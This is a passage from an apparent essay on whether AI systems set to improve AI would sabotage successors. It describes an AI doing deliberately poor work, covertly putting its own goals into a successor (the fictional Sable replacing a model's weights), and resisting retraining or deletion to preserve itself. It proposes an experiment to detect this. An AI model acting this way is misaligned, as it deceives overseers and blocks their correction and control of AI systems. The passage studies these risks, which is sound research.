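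Developers are also already directing AI systems to help improve AI. Salib said in the 2024 interview that the leading companies were deliberately building systems to help with AI research, and Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's account of how heavily its research team now uses coding agents. Some developers want to automate alignment research as well. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks this will be crucial to preventing havoc from ever-smarter systems. He may be right, but automating alignment research also means building the ability that would let a misaligned AI improve itself without risking a successor with different goals.

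An AI that is ordered to improve AI doesn't have to decide whether the improvement should happen, but it can still choose how honestly to do the work. It might refuse, do a poor job, or put its own goals into the successor, as Sable does when it replaces the weights of a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release. That last option would satisfy premise 4 even though the company ordered the improvement.

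### An experiment on successors

Researchers could test this by training an agent to hold a lasting goal and then having it train its own successor. They would vary whether the successor has the same goal and whether the original agent keeps running afterwards, which gives four cases. An agent that values its goal should do worse work when the successor's goal is different. One that values survival should do worse work when the researchers plan to delete it, and one that simply follows instructions should work equally well in all four cases. The researchers would need to test the finished successors for hidden changes, since an agent might sabotage the work without openly refusing to do it. About 75 runs of each case would usually be enough to distinguish a sabotage rate of 5 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

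They could then offer the agent a choice between faster processors and retraining that might change its goal. If Salib is right, it should choose the processors. Some agents would also learn that they were going to be replaced within a week whatever they did. If the argument about gambling is right, those agents should be more willing to accept the retraining.

An agent might recognise the test, and a goal that researchers trained into it for an experiment might be weaker than one that emerged over months of ordinary training. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. Salib expects the reluctance to matter at about human level, so a weaker model that showed no reluctance to train its replacement would not prove him wrong.
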